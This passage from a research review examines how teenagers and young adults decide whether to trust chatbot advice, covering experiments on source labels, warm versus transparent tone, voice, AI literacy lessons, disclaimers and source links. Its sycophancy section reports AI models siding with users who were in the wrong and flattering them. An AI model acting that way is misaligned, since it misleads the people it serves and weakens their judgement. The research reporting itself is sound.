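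The comparison also left out friends, although the abstract reports that 74 per cent of adolescents turn to friends for help with relationships and 69 per cent to parents. A friend may well be worse at suggesting what to say to a boyfriend but better at taking the problem seriously, which the parents did badly.

### When the topic changes the preference

When young people can't see who wrote a reply, whether they prefer an AI's or a human's depends on the topic. In *The Role of AI in Peer Support for Young People* (2024), Young and colleagues asked 622 people to judge human and AI replies to messages seeking help, without telling them who wrote each one. The participants were aged 18 to 24 and had sought and given support online, according to the University of Michigan. They preferred the AI's reply on relationships, self-expression and physical health, but a human's on suicidal thoughts.

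The human replies came from peers, adult mentors and therapists. According to Skjuve and colleagues' summary, the adult mentors did best overall and the AI second. "Human" is therefore too broad a category for this comparison, just as "grownup" was in the Michigan study of younger children.

Because participants didn't know who had written each reply, their preference when the topic was suicidal thoughts can't simply be due to the AI's reputation. Either the replies on this topic must have been different, or readers must have wanted something different from them. For example, a list of practical tips may be welcome to someone with a sports injury but seem heartless to someone who wants to die. But suicidal thoughts differ from the other topics in urgency and danger as well as sensitivity. To find out which of these matters, researchers would need to test several topics of each kind, such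 as an embarrassing but harmless rash and an urgent but unembarrassing allergic reaction.

The Norwegian researchers reasonably left out suicide, eating disorders and sexual abuse to avoid upsetting participants, so the participants' liking for ChatGPT applies only to milder problems. These results therefore don't justify a service using AI to answer every question.

### When the label made no difference

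Researchers in an Australian trial put false labels on some of their material and found that this had no detectable effect. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, Leung, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed 50 advertisements warning about vaping to 614 people aged 16 to 25 (mean 20.5). Half of the advertisements came from official health agencies. The researchers had made the other half with AI and refined them with young people's feedback.

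Each participant saw all 50 advertisements under one condition: no label, "Made with AI", "Made by the World Health Organization (WHO)" or "Made with AI, by the World Health Organization (WHO)". Some saw the WHO's name on advertisements it had no role in, and others saw an AI label on official ones. The potential harm from this mislabeling was small because every advertisement discouraged vaping.

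On a seven-point scale, the AI-made advertisements averaged 4.77 for convincingness with the AI label and 4.91 with the WHO's. Across all the advertisements, ratings were an estimated 0.14 points lower with the AI label than with the WHO label, with a plausible range from 0.40 points lower to 0.13 points higher. The AI label could therefore still make advertisements modestly less convincing. A quarter of participants could not correctly identify their label afterwards, but the results were similar without them. Participants also knew that the experiment had different conditions, which may have led some to take the labels less seriously.

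Leung and colleagues suggest that young people are used to AI and so don't think less of a message because AI wrote it. The Norwegian results cast doubt on this, because 43 per cent of those participants used ChatGPT at least weekly and many still viewed its replies less favourably once they saw its name. The kind of message seems a more likely explanation. People don't expect an advertisement to understand them, but a person who writes about her anxiety may want to know that someone has read it. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that labels wouldn't affect how young people respond to personal advice, or that they would fail as a protection.

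### A reply that feels right

In all these experiments with young people, participants rated how the advice seemed, and nobody checked those ratings against its accuracy. A reply can be kind, clear and apparently useful but still recommend a dangerous dose of a sleeping tablet. The dating study came closest to measuring trust, by asking about trustworthiness and the likelihood of acting on the advice.

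Whether a preference is well calibrated depends on which informant is more reliable. Suppose clinicians found 9 in 10 of the professionals' replies sound, compared with 8 in 10 of ChatGPT's. The Norwegians who moved towards the professionals after seeing the names would then have moved towards the more reliable informant. If the figures were reversed, the same move would be a mistake.

In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, adults found accurate but surprising advice less credible than advice that matched common expectations. One example of the surprising advice was to recommend full-fat dairy products with fewer carbohydrates to someone with high cholesterol. The difference in credibility was at least as large as the effect of the source, and it was larger when the question was whether chest pain needed emergency care. A chatbot that told people what they expected to hear could therefore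 earn high ratings without being more reliable.

Following advice doesn't show that it was good either. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Participants readily followed GPT-4o's advice after a 20-minute discussion, but their well-being did not improve. Teenagers might respond differently, but an experiment that measures only how they rate advice, or whether they decide to follow it, can't show whether they would benefit.

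The experiments also remove some of the reasons for choosing an informant. People usually decide whom to ask before they see an answer, as *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* points out, but these participants read whatever the researchers gave them. Ung.no takes one to five days to reply and ChatGPT takes seconds, but participants received both replies at the same time. They were also judging answers to somebody else's problem, and a boy who recommends the professional's reply to a stranger may still ask ChatGPT about his own panic attack.

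A version that measured calibration would need equal numbers of sound and unsound replies from each source, as graded by independent clinicians. Participants would say whether they would follow each reply, and only half of them would be told who wrote it. Suppose participants who aren't told would follow 80 per cent of ChatGPT's sound replies and 50 per cent of its unsound ones, while those who are told would follow 50 and 20 per cent. Sensitivity (d′) would be 0.84 in both groups, so naming ChatGPT would have made participants more cautious about its advice but no better at recognising when it was bad. The unsound replies should contain only mistakes that are harmless if someone believes them for ten minutes, and the researchers should correct every mistake before participants leave.

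## Testing how a chatbot's manner of speaking changes trust

Teenagers may trust a chatbot partly because it sounds friendly. Researchers can test this by giving the same advice in different tones.

### One answer in two tones

Suppose a boy asks a chatbot whether he can take paracetamol with a cold remedy. In the plain version, the chatbot tells him to check the packet first. In the warm version, it begins "Oh no, colds are miserable!" and then gives the same instruction. The tone is no evidence of whether the instruction is right, so well-calibrated readers would accept both versions equally often. Readers who accept the warm version more often are relying on its tone.

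Comforting words can change the advice as well as the tone. "Don't worry, you'll be fine," for example, makes a claim about the risk. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers in a warmer tone. The instructions were to keep every fact, add little length, write as if to a trusted friend and offer reassurance. Because the reassurance could make a danger sound smaller, anyone using this method should check the warm answers for that.

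Outside the laboratory, a chatbot's warmth may be a sign of lower reliability. According to that paper's title, training models to be warm made them less reliable, so a teenager who trusts the warmer of two real chatbots could be choosing the worse informant.

### Two conversations about a group project

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) tested two chatbot tones on 284 pairs of American parents and adolescents. The adolescents were 11 to 15 years old, with a mean age of 13. Everyone read two conversations, in random order, in which a pupil tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The researchers generated both conversations with GPT-4.5 and kept them similar in length (175 and 179 words).

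One chatbot used a relational style, which sounds like a caring friend. It called the pupil "super brave" and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens." The other used a transparent style, which is supportive but makes clear that the speaker is an AI without feelings. It said that "AI doesn't experience feelings" and described the way many students react to being ignored. Both encouraged the pupil to tell the group how it had felt.

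The adolescents then rated each chatbot from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The chatbot's style affected trust less than anything else. Adolescents rated trust on a single scale from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust", so some may have been thinking of the chatbot's advice and others of whether they would tell it a secret.

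Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to things. Kim and colleagues use a theory by Epley and colleagues that people who want company are more inclined to see a mind in something that responds to them. The human-likeness score is only a rough measure of anthropomorphism. It averages five scales, including "fake" to "realistic" and "communicates poorly" to "communicates clearly", so an adolescent could give a high score to a chatbot that writes like a person without believing that it cares about anyone.

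Adolescents also chose which chatbot they would rather talk to, and parents chose one for their child. Excluding people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot, 67 per cent of adolescents and 53 per cent of parents preferred the relational chatbot, while 14 per cent of adolescents and 29 per cent of parents preferred the transparent one. The rest liked both equally. The excluded group included 27 adolescents who wanted neither chatbot. When everyone is counted, about 60 per cent of adolescents and half of parents preferred the relational chatbot.

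The parents' form described the options as the friendly "best-friend" chatbot and the honest "helper" chatbot, while the adolescents' form called them only Chatbot A and Chatbot B. Few parents would want a dishonest chatbot for their child, so the word "honest" may explain some of the difference between parents' and adolescents' answers.

### Was the transparent chatbot as helpful?

Adolescents evidently found the relational chatbot more helpful than the transparent one. Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two similarly helpful, and they recommend transparency partly because it doesn't seem to reduce helpfulness. But the gap in average helpfulness ratings (0.41) is larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which they treat as a real difference. Even if each adolescent's two helpfulness ratings were unrelated, which would make the estimate less precise than it probably is, the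 plausible range for the helpfulness gap would be 0.23 to 0.59.

Even so, the paper's test for helpfulness was not statistically significant (p = 0.082), probably because of how the models adjusted for characteristics such as age. Unless researchers first subtract the average age from each participant's age, a model of this kind can test the difference for a child aged zero, which it estimates very imprecisely.

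This would explain some odd results elsewhere in the paper. The test statistic F, which is higher when the evidence for a difference is stronger, is about 5 for human-likeness in the main analysis but about 101 in a supplementary analysis that accounts for mental health diagnoses. For helpfulness, it rises from 3 to 32. This explanation is a guess, but the gap in the averages doesn't depend on it.

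It is also unclear which feature of the transparent chatbot made it seem less helpful. Besides saying that AI has no feelings, it avoided the word "I", gave less praise and referred to research. The pupil's lines differed too. The pupil thanked the relational chatbot, which readers could take as a sign that it had helped, but told the transparent one about a fear of seeming annoying.

A chatbot can be warm and still admit to being a machine. It might write, "That sounds horrible, and no wonder you're upset. I'm an AI, so I can't know how it feels, but I can help you plan what to say." Researchers could write four versions of one conversation, in which the chatbot is either warm or plain and either does or doesn't admit to being an AI, and keep the adolescent's lines identical. They could then tell whether adolescents dislike the admission itself or just the lack of warmth.

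The participants also read somebody else's conversation. On an ordinary day, a 13-year-old may find "I've got your back" a bit silly, but she may feel differently when her own friends have ignored her. Over several weeks, the promise could mean more to her or start to sound automatic. Neither chatbot gave bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether the relational style would make adolescents accept bad advice.

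### Who preferred the friendlier chatbot

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have weaker family relationships and more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. Kim and colleagues measured these with questionnaires on which the average score in a reference population is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. Parents' ratings of family relationships averaged 46.6 for the first group and 51.9 for the second. The adolescents' own ratings of stress averaged 55.8 for the first group and 51.6 for the second, and their ratings of anxiety averaged 51.3 and 44.9.

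Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had weaker friendships than those who liked both chatbots equally, but not reliably weaker than those who preferred the transparent chatbot. The groups did not differ reliably in loneliness or depressive symptoms.

The paper describes the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents. But those who preferred it had an anxiety score of 51.3, which is close to average, whereas the 35 or so who preferred the transparent chatbot were unusually calm. A company that treated a preference for the relational style as a warning sign would flag most of the age group. The study also can't show whether stress causes the preference.

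### When a warm chatbot is wrong

Researchers have to include wrong answers to find out whether warmth increases over-reliance. Yazan and colleagues did so in their experiment on checking, but they tested only adults, aged 19 to 78 (mean 45.9). Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot. The other half used a warm one that gave the same answers but added emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and cheerfully offered to explore the topic further.

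The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 3.9 times. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance. But the odds of agreeing with a right answer rose almost as much, by a factor of 1.9, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept answers in general, a change in response bias (c), without affecting how well they told right answers from wrong ones. It had no reliable effect on their overall accuracy or on whether they checked other sources.

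Still, accepting more answers is harmful when the wrong ones are dangerous. The effect of warmth may also be larger than this experiment suggests, because nobody used a cold chatbot. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm one. It is unknown whether 14-year-olds would respond the same way.

A chatbot's ability to hold a conversation doesn't seem to be enough to raise trust. *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot* (2026) describes a test of two prototypes with 224 participants (mean age 16.8). Both prototypes directed participants to support for problems such as cyberbullying and sexual blackmail, one through conversation and the other through menus. Participants' trust in the two differed little, and in each case 63 per cent were willing to click on the recommended links.

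Participants who trusted a prototype more were more likely to click its links. But the researchers defined trust as finding the chatbot usable and its resources relevant, and people click on links they find relevant, so the result doesn't establish that a friendlier chatbot would get more teenagers to seek help.

### An attractive voice

A chatbot that speaks aloud gives listeners another cue, its voice. In *Influence of strangers' vocal attractiveness on adolescents' epistemic trust*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 243 Chinese students aged 12 to 22 (mean 17.3) listen to strangers reading one-sentence summaries of science news. The students rated how trustworthy each summary sounded, from 1 to 7. Other people had already rated the voices' attractiveness on a similar scale. Trust rose by 0.09 points for each extra point of attractiveness.

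In a second study with 258 students of the same age range, some solved reasoning puzzles before listening and others picked their favourites from sets of four landscape photographs. An attractive voice raised trust by 0.12 points after the puzzles and 0.23 after the photographs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that analytical thinking weakens the effect of an attractive voice. However, students in the first study did neither task, and their trust rose by only 0.09, so the photographs may have strengthened the effect instead. Picking favourite landscapes could well encourage people to judge by appearances.

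All these effects are small. A voice three points more attractive would raise trust by about 0.3 to 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. Each voice read a different summary, so some of the effect may come from the topics, although the researchers adjusted for how trustworthy a group of adults had found the written version of each summary.

A company can give its chatbot a pleasant voice for every answer, right or wrong, so the voice is no guide to accuracy. If synthetic voices affect teenagers as these human voices did, teenagers would trust a chatbot with a pleasant voice slightly more, even when its answers were wrong. To test this, researchers should have several synthetic voices each read the same right and wrong answers.

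### A chatbot that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Unlike a warm tone, it changes the content of the advice. Suppose a girl leaves a friend out of her birthday party over a small quarrel and asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. A sycophantic chatbot tells her she did what was right for her. A warm chatbot can still disagree, by telling her that it makes sense to feel hurt but that her friend probably feels hurt too.

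A chatbot's agreement is useful evidence only if it agrees more often with people who are right than with people who are wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 AI models posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. If they took the writer's side 90 per cent of the time when the writer was in the right, a chatbot's agreement should raise a girl's estimate of the chance that she was right from 50 per cent to only 64 per cent.

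People seem to give weight to a chatbot's agreement. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants, whose mean age was 38. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed them. Those whose chatbot took their side ended up about a point more convinced that they were right, on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to make amends.

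In Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants put more trust in a chatbot that agreed with them than in one that opposed them, rating its competence 8 per cent higher and its morality 9 per cent higher. They called both chatbots "objective" or "fair" about equally often, so many apparently didn't notice the flattery. The comparison was rather extreme, though, because the researchers had instructed the opposing chatbot to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A chatbot that weighed up both sides might have lost less trust.

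Another of these experiments varied warmth separately from agreement. The 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a chatbot's reply that either agreed or disagreed with them, in a friendly or machine-like tone. Friendliness did not reliably change how right they felt. When the tone was machine-like, participants rated agreeing replies about 0.6 points higher for morality than disagreeing ones, on a scale from 0 to 7. Judging by the preprint's figures, this difference almost disappeared when the tone was friendly. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a friendly chatbot can tell people they are wrong without seeming less moral.

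Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the ordinary version of a chatbot with three others: one that put accuracy first, one that was gently sycophantic and one that was strongly sycophantic. They first had a simulated user repeatedly press each version to accept wrong answers. The accuracy-first version was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 per cent.

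Two groups of about 200 people, recruited through a survey platform for adults, then used one version each to discuss policy questions or improve their emails. They trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one. This isn't necessarily poor calibration, because they never saw the versions' scores and were discussing matters with no agreed right answer, such as a four-day working week. But a company that relied on users' ratings could choose the less accurate chatbot. Participants trusted the sycophantic versions no more than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 72 per cent of the time in one test. However, each group had only about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

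Some people lose trust once they notice a chatbot's flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses users' online discussions of ChatGPT. About 1.3 per cent of these discussions described sycophancy as a reason for distrust. Other users valued the validation, and one said it had really improved somebody's mental health. The analysis would miss people who never noticed the flattery, because they would have had no reason to post about it.

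### When the alternative is asking nobody

The best argument for a warm chatbot is that it may help teenagers who would otherwise keep a problem to themselves. In McBain and colleagues' survey, most of the young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody they were doing so. According to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*, the psychologist Thao Ha and colleagues argue in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* that AI may particularly help teenagers who are disabled, LGBTQIA+, living in rural areas or without access to a counsellor. If a chatbot keeps reminding such a teenager that it has no feelings, she may stop using it before it suggests that she talk to a relative.

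Ha and colleagues also give reasons against taking quarrels to a chatbot. Teenagers learn to settle arguments by having them, so a girl who takes each quarrel to a chatbot gets less practice. She may also come to expect friends to reply at once and always take her side. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) offers some experimental support for this worry, based on five studies with 3,075 participants. Longer studies are needed to show whether the effect also occurs in teenagers, who are still learning what to expect of friends. According to ASU News, Ha's team is recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners to follow for 18 months.

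Which argument is stronger depends on what the chatbot replaces. A warm chatbot may be an improvement for a boy who has nobody to talk to, but a loss if it replaces conversations with a patient older sister. Both can be true of the same boy at different times, because his sister may not always be home.

Most of the objections, though, are to flattery and false claims of affection, and a chatbot can be kind without either. The best-rated dating advice accepted teenagers' feelings while questioning their interpretation, and friendly disagreement reduced trust only slightly among the adults Cheng and colleagues studied. The harder problem is that kindness may also make a wrong answer about paracetamol easier to accept, and a lonely teenager has fewer people to correct it.

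## Testing labels, warnings and lessons

A chatbot's tone, fluency and voice are poor guides to whether its answer is right. Labels and warnings are meant to give teenagers better cues, and lessons are meant to help them use the cues they already have. Teenagers still decide for themselves whether to trust the answer, so labels, warnings and lessons work only if they improve that judgement.

### When a warning does more good than harm

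In *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele*, an Estonian paper on over-reliance among high-school students, Puppart (2025) counted a lesson as effective only if students accepted fewer of a chatbot's wrong answers and did not reject significantly more of its right ones. Both conditions are sensible, but comparing the two error rates directly can mislead.

Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. A warning lowers a girl's over-reliance rate, the share of wrong answers she accepts, from 60 to 40 per cent. It also raises her under-reliance rate, the share of right answers she rejects, from 10 to 20 per cent. She now accepts 2 fewer of the 10 wrong answers and rejects 9 more of the 90 right ones. Although over-reliance fell by twice as many percentage points as under-reliance rose, the warning helps her only if accepting a wrong answer does more than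 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

The effect must also last. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites evidence that "inoculation", which prepares people for misinformation by showing them how it works, weakens after about 13 days unless someone repeats it. A test on the day of the lesson would not detect this decline.

People can do better with help without learning anything. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judging whether news items were real or fake were 21 percentage points more accurate while a chatbot was helping them. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items right after using the chatbot had fallen by 15.3 points. Conner-Simons reports in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* that the study followed only 67 people.

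Researchers should test a lesson's effect weeks later, without giving the teenagers any help. A label, unlike a lesson, stays on the screen, so researchers should check whether teenagers still notice it after seeing it hundreds of times.

### Four minutes of reading

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short lesson with 36 Estonian students aged 18 and 19 in their last year of high school. Seventeen, chosen at random, read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The other 19 read the same introduction plus an explanation of how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The longer text took them 4.3 minutes on average.

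All the students then tried eight maths puzzles written for grades 7 and 8. Each came with a screenshot of a solution by GPT-4o, and four of the solutions were wrong. Students first decided whether to use ChatGPT's answer. If they rejected it, they chose from four other answers.

| | Brief introduction | Longer text | Difference in percentage points (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | 55.9% | 48.7% | −7 (−27 to +13) |
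| Under-reliance rate | 19.1% | 36.8% | +18 (+2 to +33) |

Overall, students accepted 52.1 per cent of the wrong answers. In one puzzle, ChatGPT concluded that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its answer.

The longer text did not reliably reduce over-reliance, and students who read it rejected almost twice as many right answers as students given the brief introduction. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from each group's average rates, was 0.37 with the longer text and 0.73 with the brief introduction. The longer text therefore seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at spotting errors.

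Puppart and Aru doubt that general suspicion explains the result, because suspicion should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall slightly, and with so few students the true fall could be as large as 27 points. A bigger trial might show that the text makes students accept fewer answers, both right and wrong.

Students who took longer over wrong answers accepted fewer of them, which Puppart and Aru see as a sign that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. But students who took longer over right answers also accepted fewer of those, so just telling students to slow down might make them reject more answers of both kinds.

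How the researchers selected students may also have affected the result. Only 10 of the 72 schools they invited took part. They excluded five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, which removed careless readers from only one group. If careful readers reject more answers in general, this exclusion could explain part of the rise in under-reliance.

Puppart and Aru chose the puzzles to produce a 50 per cent error rate, which makes the lesson look less harmful than it might be in everyday use. If the two groups' error rates stayed the same with a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time, the longer text would lead a student to accept about one fewer wrong answer and reject 16 more right ones out of 100 answers. Students might behave differently with a better chatbot.

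Students also need to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, but they found it in only 22 of 69 cases. A girl who distrusts a chatbot's advice about two medicines, for example, still needs to know whether she can take them together.

Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text did reduce both kinds of error. Most research of this kind has tested university students, who may trust the simulated AI systems in such experiments less than they trust ChatGPT.

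### Lessons with practice

A longer lesson produced more encouraging results with younger pupils. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) compared 76 French pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. All were in grade 8 or 9, typically aged 13 to 15. The workshop explained why chatbots make mistakes. Pupils then practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer, judging the answer and improving the question.

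Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, as in the earlier French experiment with precise and vague suggested questions.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague suggested question | 67% | 52% |
| Accepted a precise suggested question | 79% | 74% |
| Asked a follow-up after accepting a vague question | 28% | 59% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

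In the first two rows, pupils rejected clearly more of the bad suggestions and hardly any more of the good ones, which is roughly what a good measure should achieve. But their ability to tell good suggestions from bad was not reliably higher (d′ of 0.53 compared with 0.28), and they were judging suggested questions to ask rather than whether to believe answers. When pupils judged whether the chatbot's answers were correct, those from the workshop distinguished more sharply between answers to precise and vague questions.

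The workshop may have helped mainly by teaching pupils how to act on their doubts. Pupils who had not attended scored about 4 points lower, out of 20, when they replaced a precise question with their own than when they kept it. Pupils who had attended showed no such drop.

The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's because the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so one group may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Two days is also too short to establish a lasting habit, and the workshop did not cover checking facts against other sources.

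*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a trial closer to what is needed. It randomly assigned 24 classes (480 second-year students at Chinese vocational colleges) to four weekly sessions on making career decisions. Some classes used AI, some used written prompts for weighing up a decision, some used both and some used neither. The prompts became shorter each week until only a final cue remained.

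After the prompts were removed, students from the AI classes all judged the same ten pieces of AI advice. Some of the advice was right. The rest contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, clashed with the person's values or relied on too little information. Students had to respond suitably to each piece and explain their response, so rejecting everything would have earned a poor score.

The registry entry doesn't give results or ages, though the students were probably close to 20. Xiong registered the trial only after it had ended, which makes it harder to check whether the analysis followed the original plan. *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era* is a planned Chinese trial of a 45-minute lesson for about 3,000 pupils in grades 7 and 8. The lesson aims to strengthen their sense of purpose rather than their ability to judge answers.

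Schools are going ahead without such results. Estonia plans to train 48,000 students and 6,700 teachers over two years in a national programme called AI Leap, according to Euronews (2026). The programme is large enough for its organisers to test the lessons by starting some schools a term later than others.

More knowledge of AI may not always improve calibration. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* reports that people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, while very experienced users may rely on AI too much. Experienced users may differ from other people in ways besides their experience, so this finding doesn't establish that advanced lessons would do harm.

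### AI labels on comments and news

A source label shows whether a human or an AI produced something, but not whether it is true. In *See, trust, and interact*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on 60 students aged 15 to 18 at a high school in Henan, China. They ran the experiment in June 2025, about three months before China's labelling rules took effect.

Each student saw six social media posts with replies from an AI bot and six news posts with AI-generated pictures. Half of the news was fake. The researchers randomly assigned students to see no labels, simple labels or more detailed ones. They tracked the students' eye movements and collected 54 valid questionnaires.

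| | Simple label, compared with none | Detailed label, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to bot posts | More on the bot's account details, but less viewing time overall (1.3 seconds, down from 1.7) | Less viewing time (1.2 seconds) |
| Trust in the bot | Higher | No reliable change |
| Willingness to interact with the bot | Higher | No reliable change |
| Attention to news posts | More viewing time (2.8 seconds, up from 2.5) | Less viewing time (2.3 seconds) |
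| Response to news posts | Less trust in the content | Less willingness to share |

The higher trust in labelled bots contrasts with the Norwegian experiment, in which young people thought less of ChatGPT's advice once they saw its name. The Norwegians compared ChatGPT's advice on personal problems with that of health professionals, whereas the Chinese students read a bot's remarks on subjects such as courage, where little depended on the answer. Chen and colleagues also cite a survey in which 87 per cent of the Chinese public said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans.

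Students trusted labelled news less, but their trust may not have been better calibrated. Half of the news was true, and Chen and colleagues do not report that labels helped students tell the true half from the fake half, so some of the lost trust may have been under-reliance. In interviews, some students doubted labelled material too much and mistook unlabelled AI material for human work. If platforms label only some AI material, teenagers may trust the rest more than they should.

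The comparison between simple and detailed labels is hard to interpret. The detailed label on pictures told students to be careful, but the one on bots only described the technology, and students saw that description only if they moved the cursor over the label. The groups were also small, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so some of the differences may be due to chance. None of the students held a conversation with a bot.

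### A disclaimer nobody remembers

A disclaimer gives the same warning about every answer, so it can't help a teenager tell right answers from wrong ones, but it might prompt her to check. As of January 2026, ChatGPT's disclaimer read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information."

Evidence on disclaimers comes mainly from adults. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues showed 508 German adults (mean age 50) a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first read a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The warning did not significantly affect how trustworthy participants found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitude to chatbots mattered much more.

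Fifty-five per cent of participants failed a question about what they had been told, but excluding them gave similar results. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a moderate effect. However, all the information was correct, so participants had no reason to trust it less. An ideal disclaimer would reduce trust in wrong answers without changing trust in correct ones, and this experiment tested only the effect on correct answers.

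In another experiment with adults, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson had 400 people answer logic questions from the US law school admission test or estimate quantities from pictures, with advice from a language model that was sometimes wrong. They tested a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. The disclaimer was the most effective at improving people's choices about when to follow the model, but only on the logic questions. Highlighting and hinting reduced over-reliance but did not improve those choices.

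*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, takes the same experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That conclusion seems to underrate the disclaimer slightly. The more worrying result is that people generally gained more confidence when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice.

### Links, explanations and contradictions

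Links to sources let readers check a particular answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions each, along with a chatbot's answer to each question. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
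|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Only adding links without an explanation clearly increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones.

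The best choice still depends on how often the chatbot is right. When half of its answers are wrong, people do slightly better with links alone (53 per cent correct) than with links and an explanation (52 per cent). If people agreed at the same rates with a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would do better with both (74 per cent) than with links alone (69 per cent).

Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, those who clicked still got only 37 per cent of the questions right, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. All the links were real and relevant, but a teenager who treats any link as proof would be misled by a fabricated one.

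Some explanations contradicted themselves. One answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it was consistent. Software that pointed out contradictions might therefore help, though many wrong explanations are consistent.

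Correct AI explanations may not make up for misleading ones. In a trial with 111 novice medical students, misleading explanations made diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve them (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

### Admitting doubt and answering first

A chatbot that expressed doubt only when it was likely to be wrong would give teenagers a cue that, unlike a disclaimer, varies from answer to answer. Puppart describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI used a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but".

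Chatbots often sound more certain than they are, so it is hard to make their hedges reflect real uncertainty. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that instructing language models to express uncertainty helped, but even with the best instructions they often sounded confident when their uncertainty was high or hedged when it was low. If a chatbot hedges only occasionally, a teenager may reasonably but wrongly conclude that its other answers are safe to trust.

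Another approach is to make users think before they see the answer. Puppart summarises an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people used advice from a simulated AI to choose healthier ingredients for a meal. Making them wait for the advice, or answer alone first, reduced over-reliance, but they still accepted 26 per cent of the wrong suggestions. A teenager who has committed to a wrong guess might also be less willing to accept a right answer.

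No trial appears to have tested whether teenagers rely on a chatbot more appropriately when it expresses uncertainty, or when they are prompted to answer first or to check elsewhere. The table includes the accuracy reminder and the transparent style from earlier sections.

| Measure | Cue it adds | Evidence | Ages tested | How it can backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
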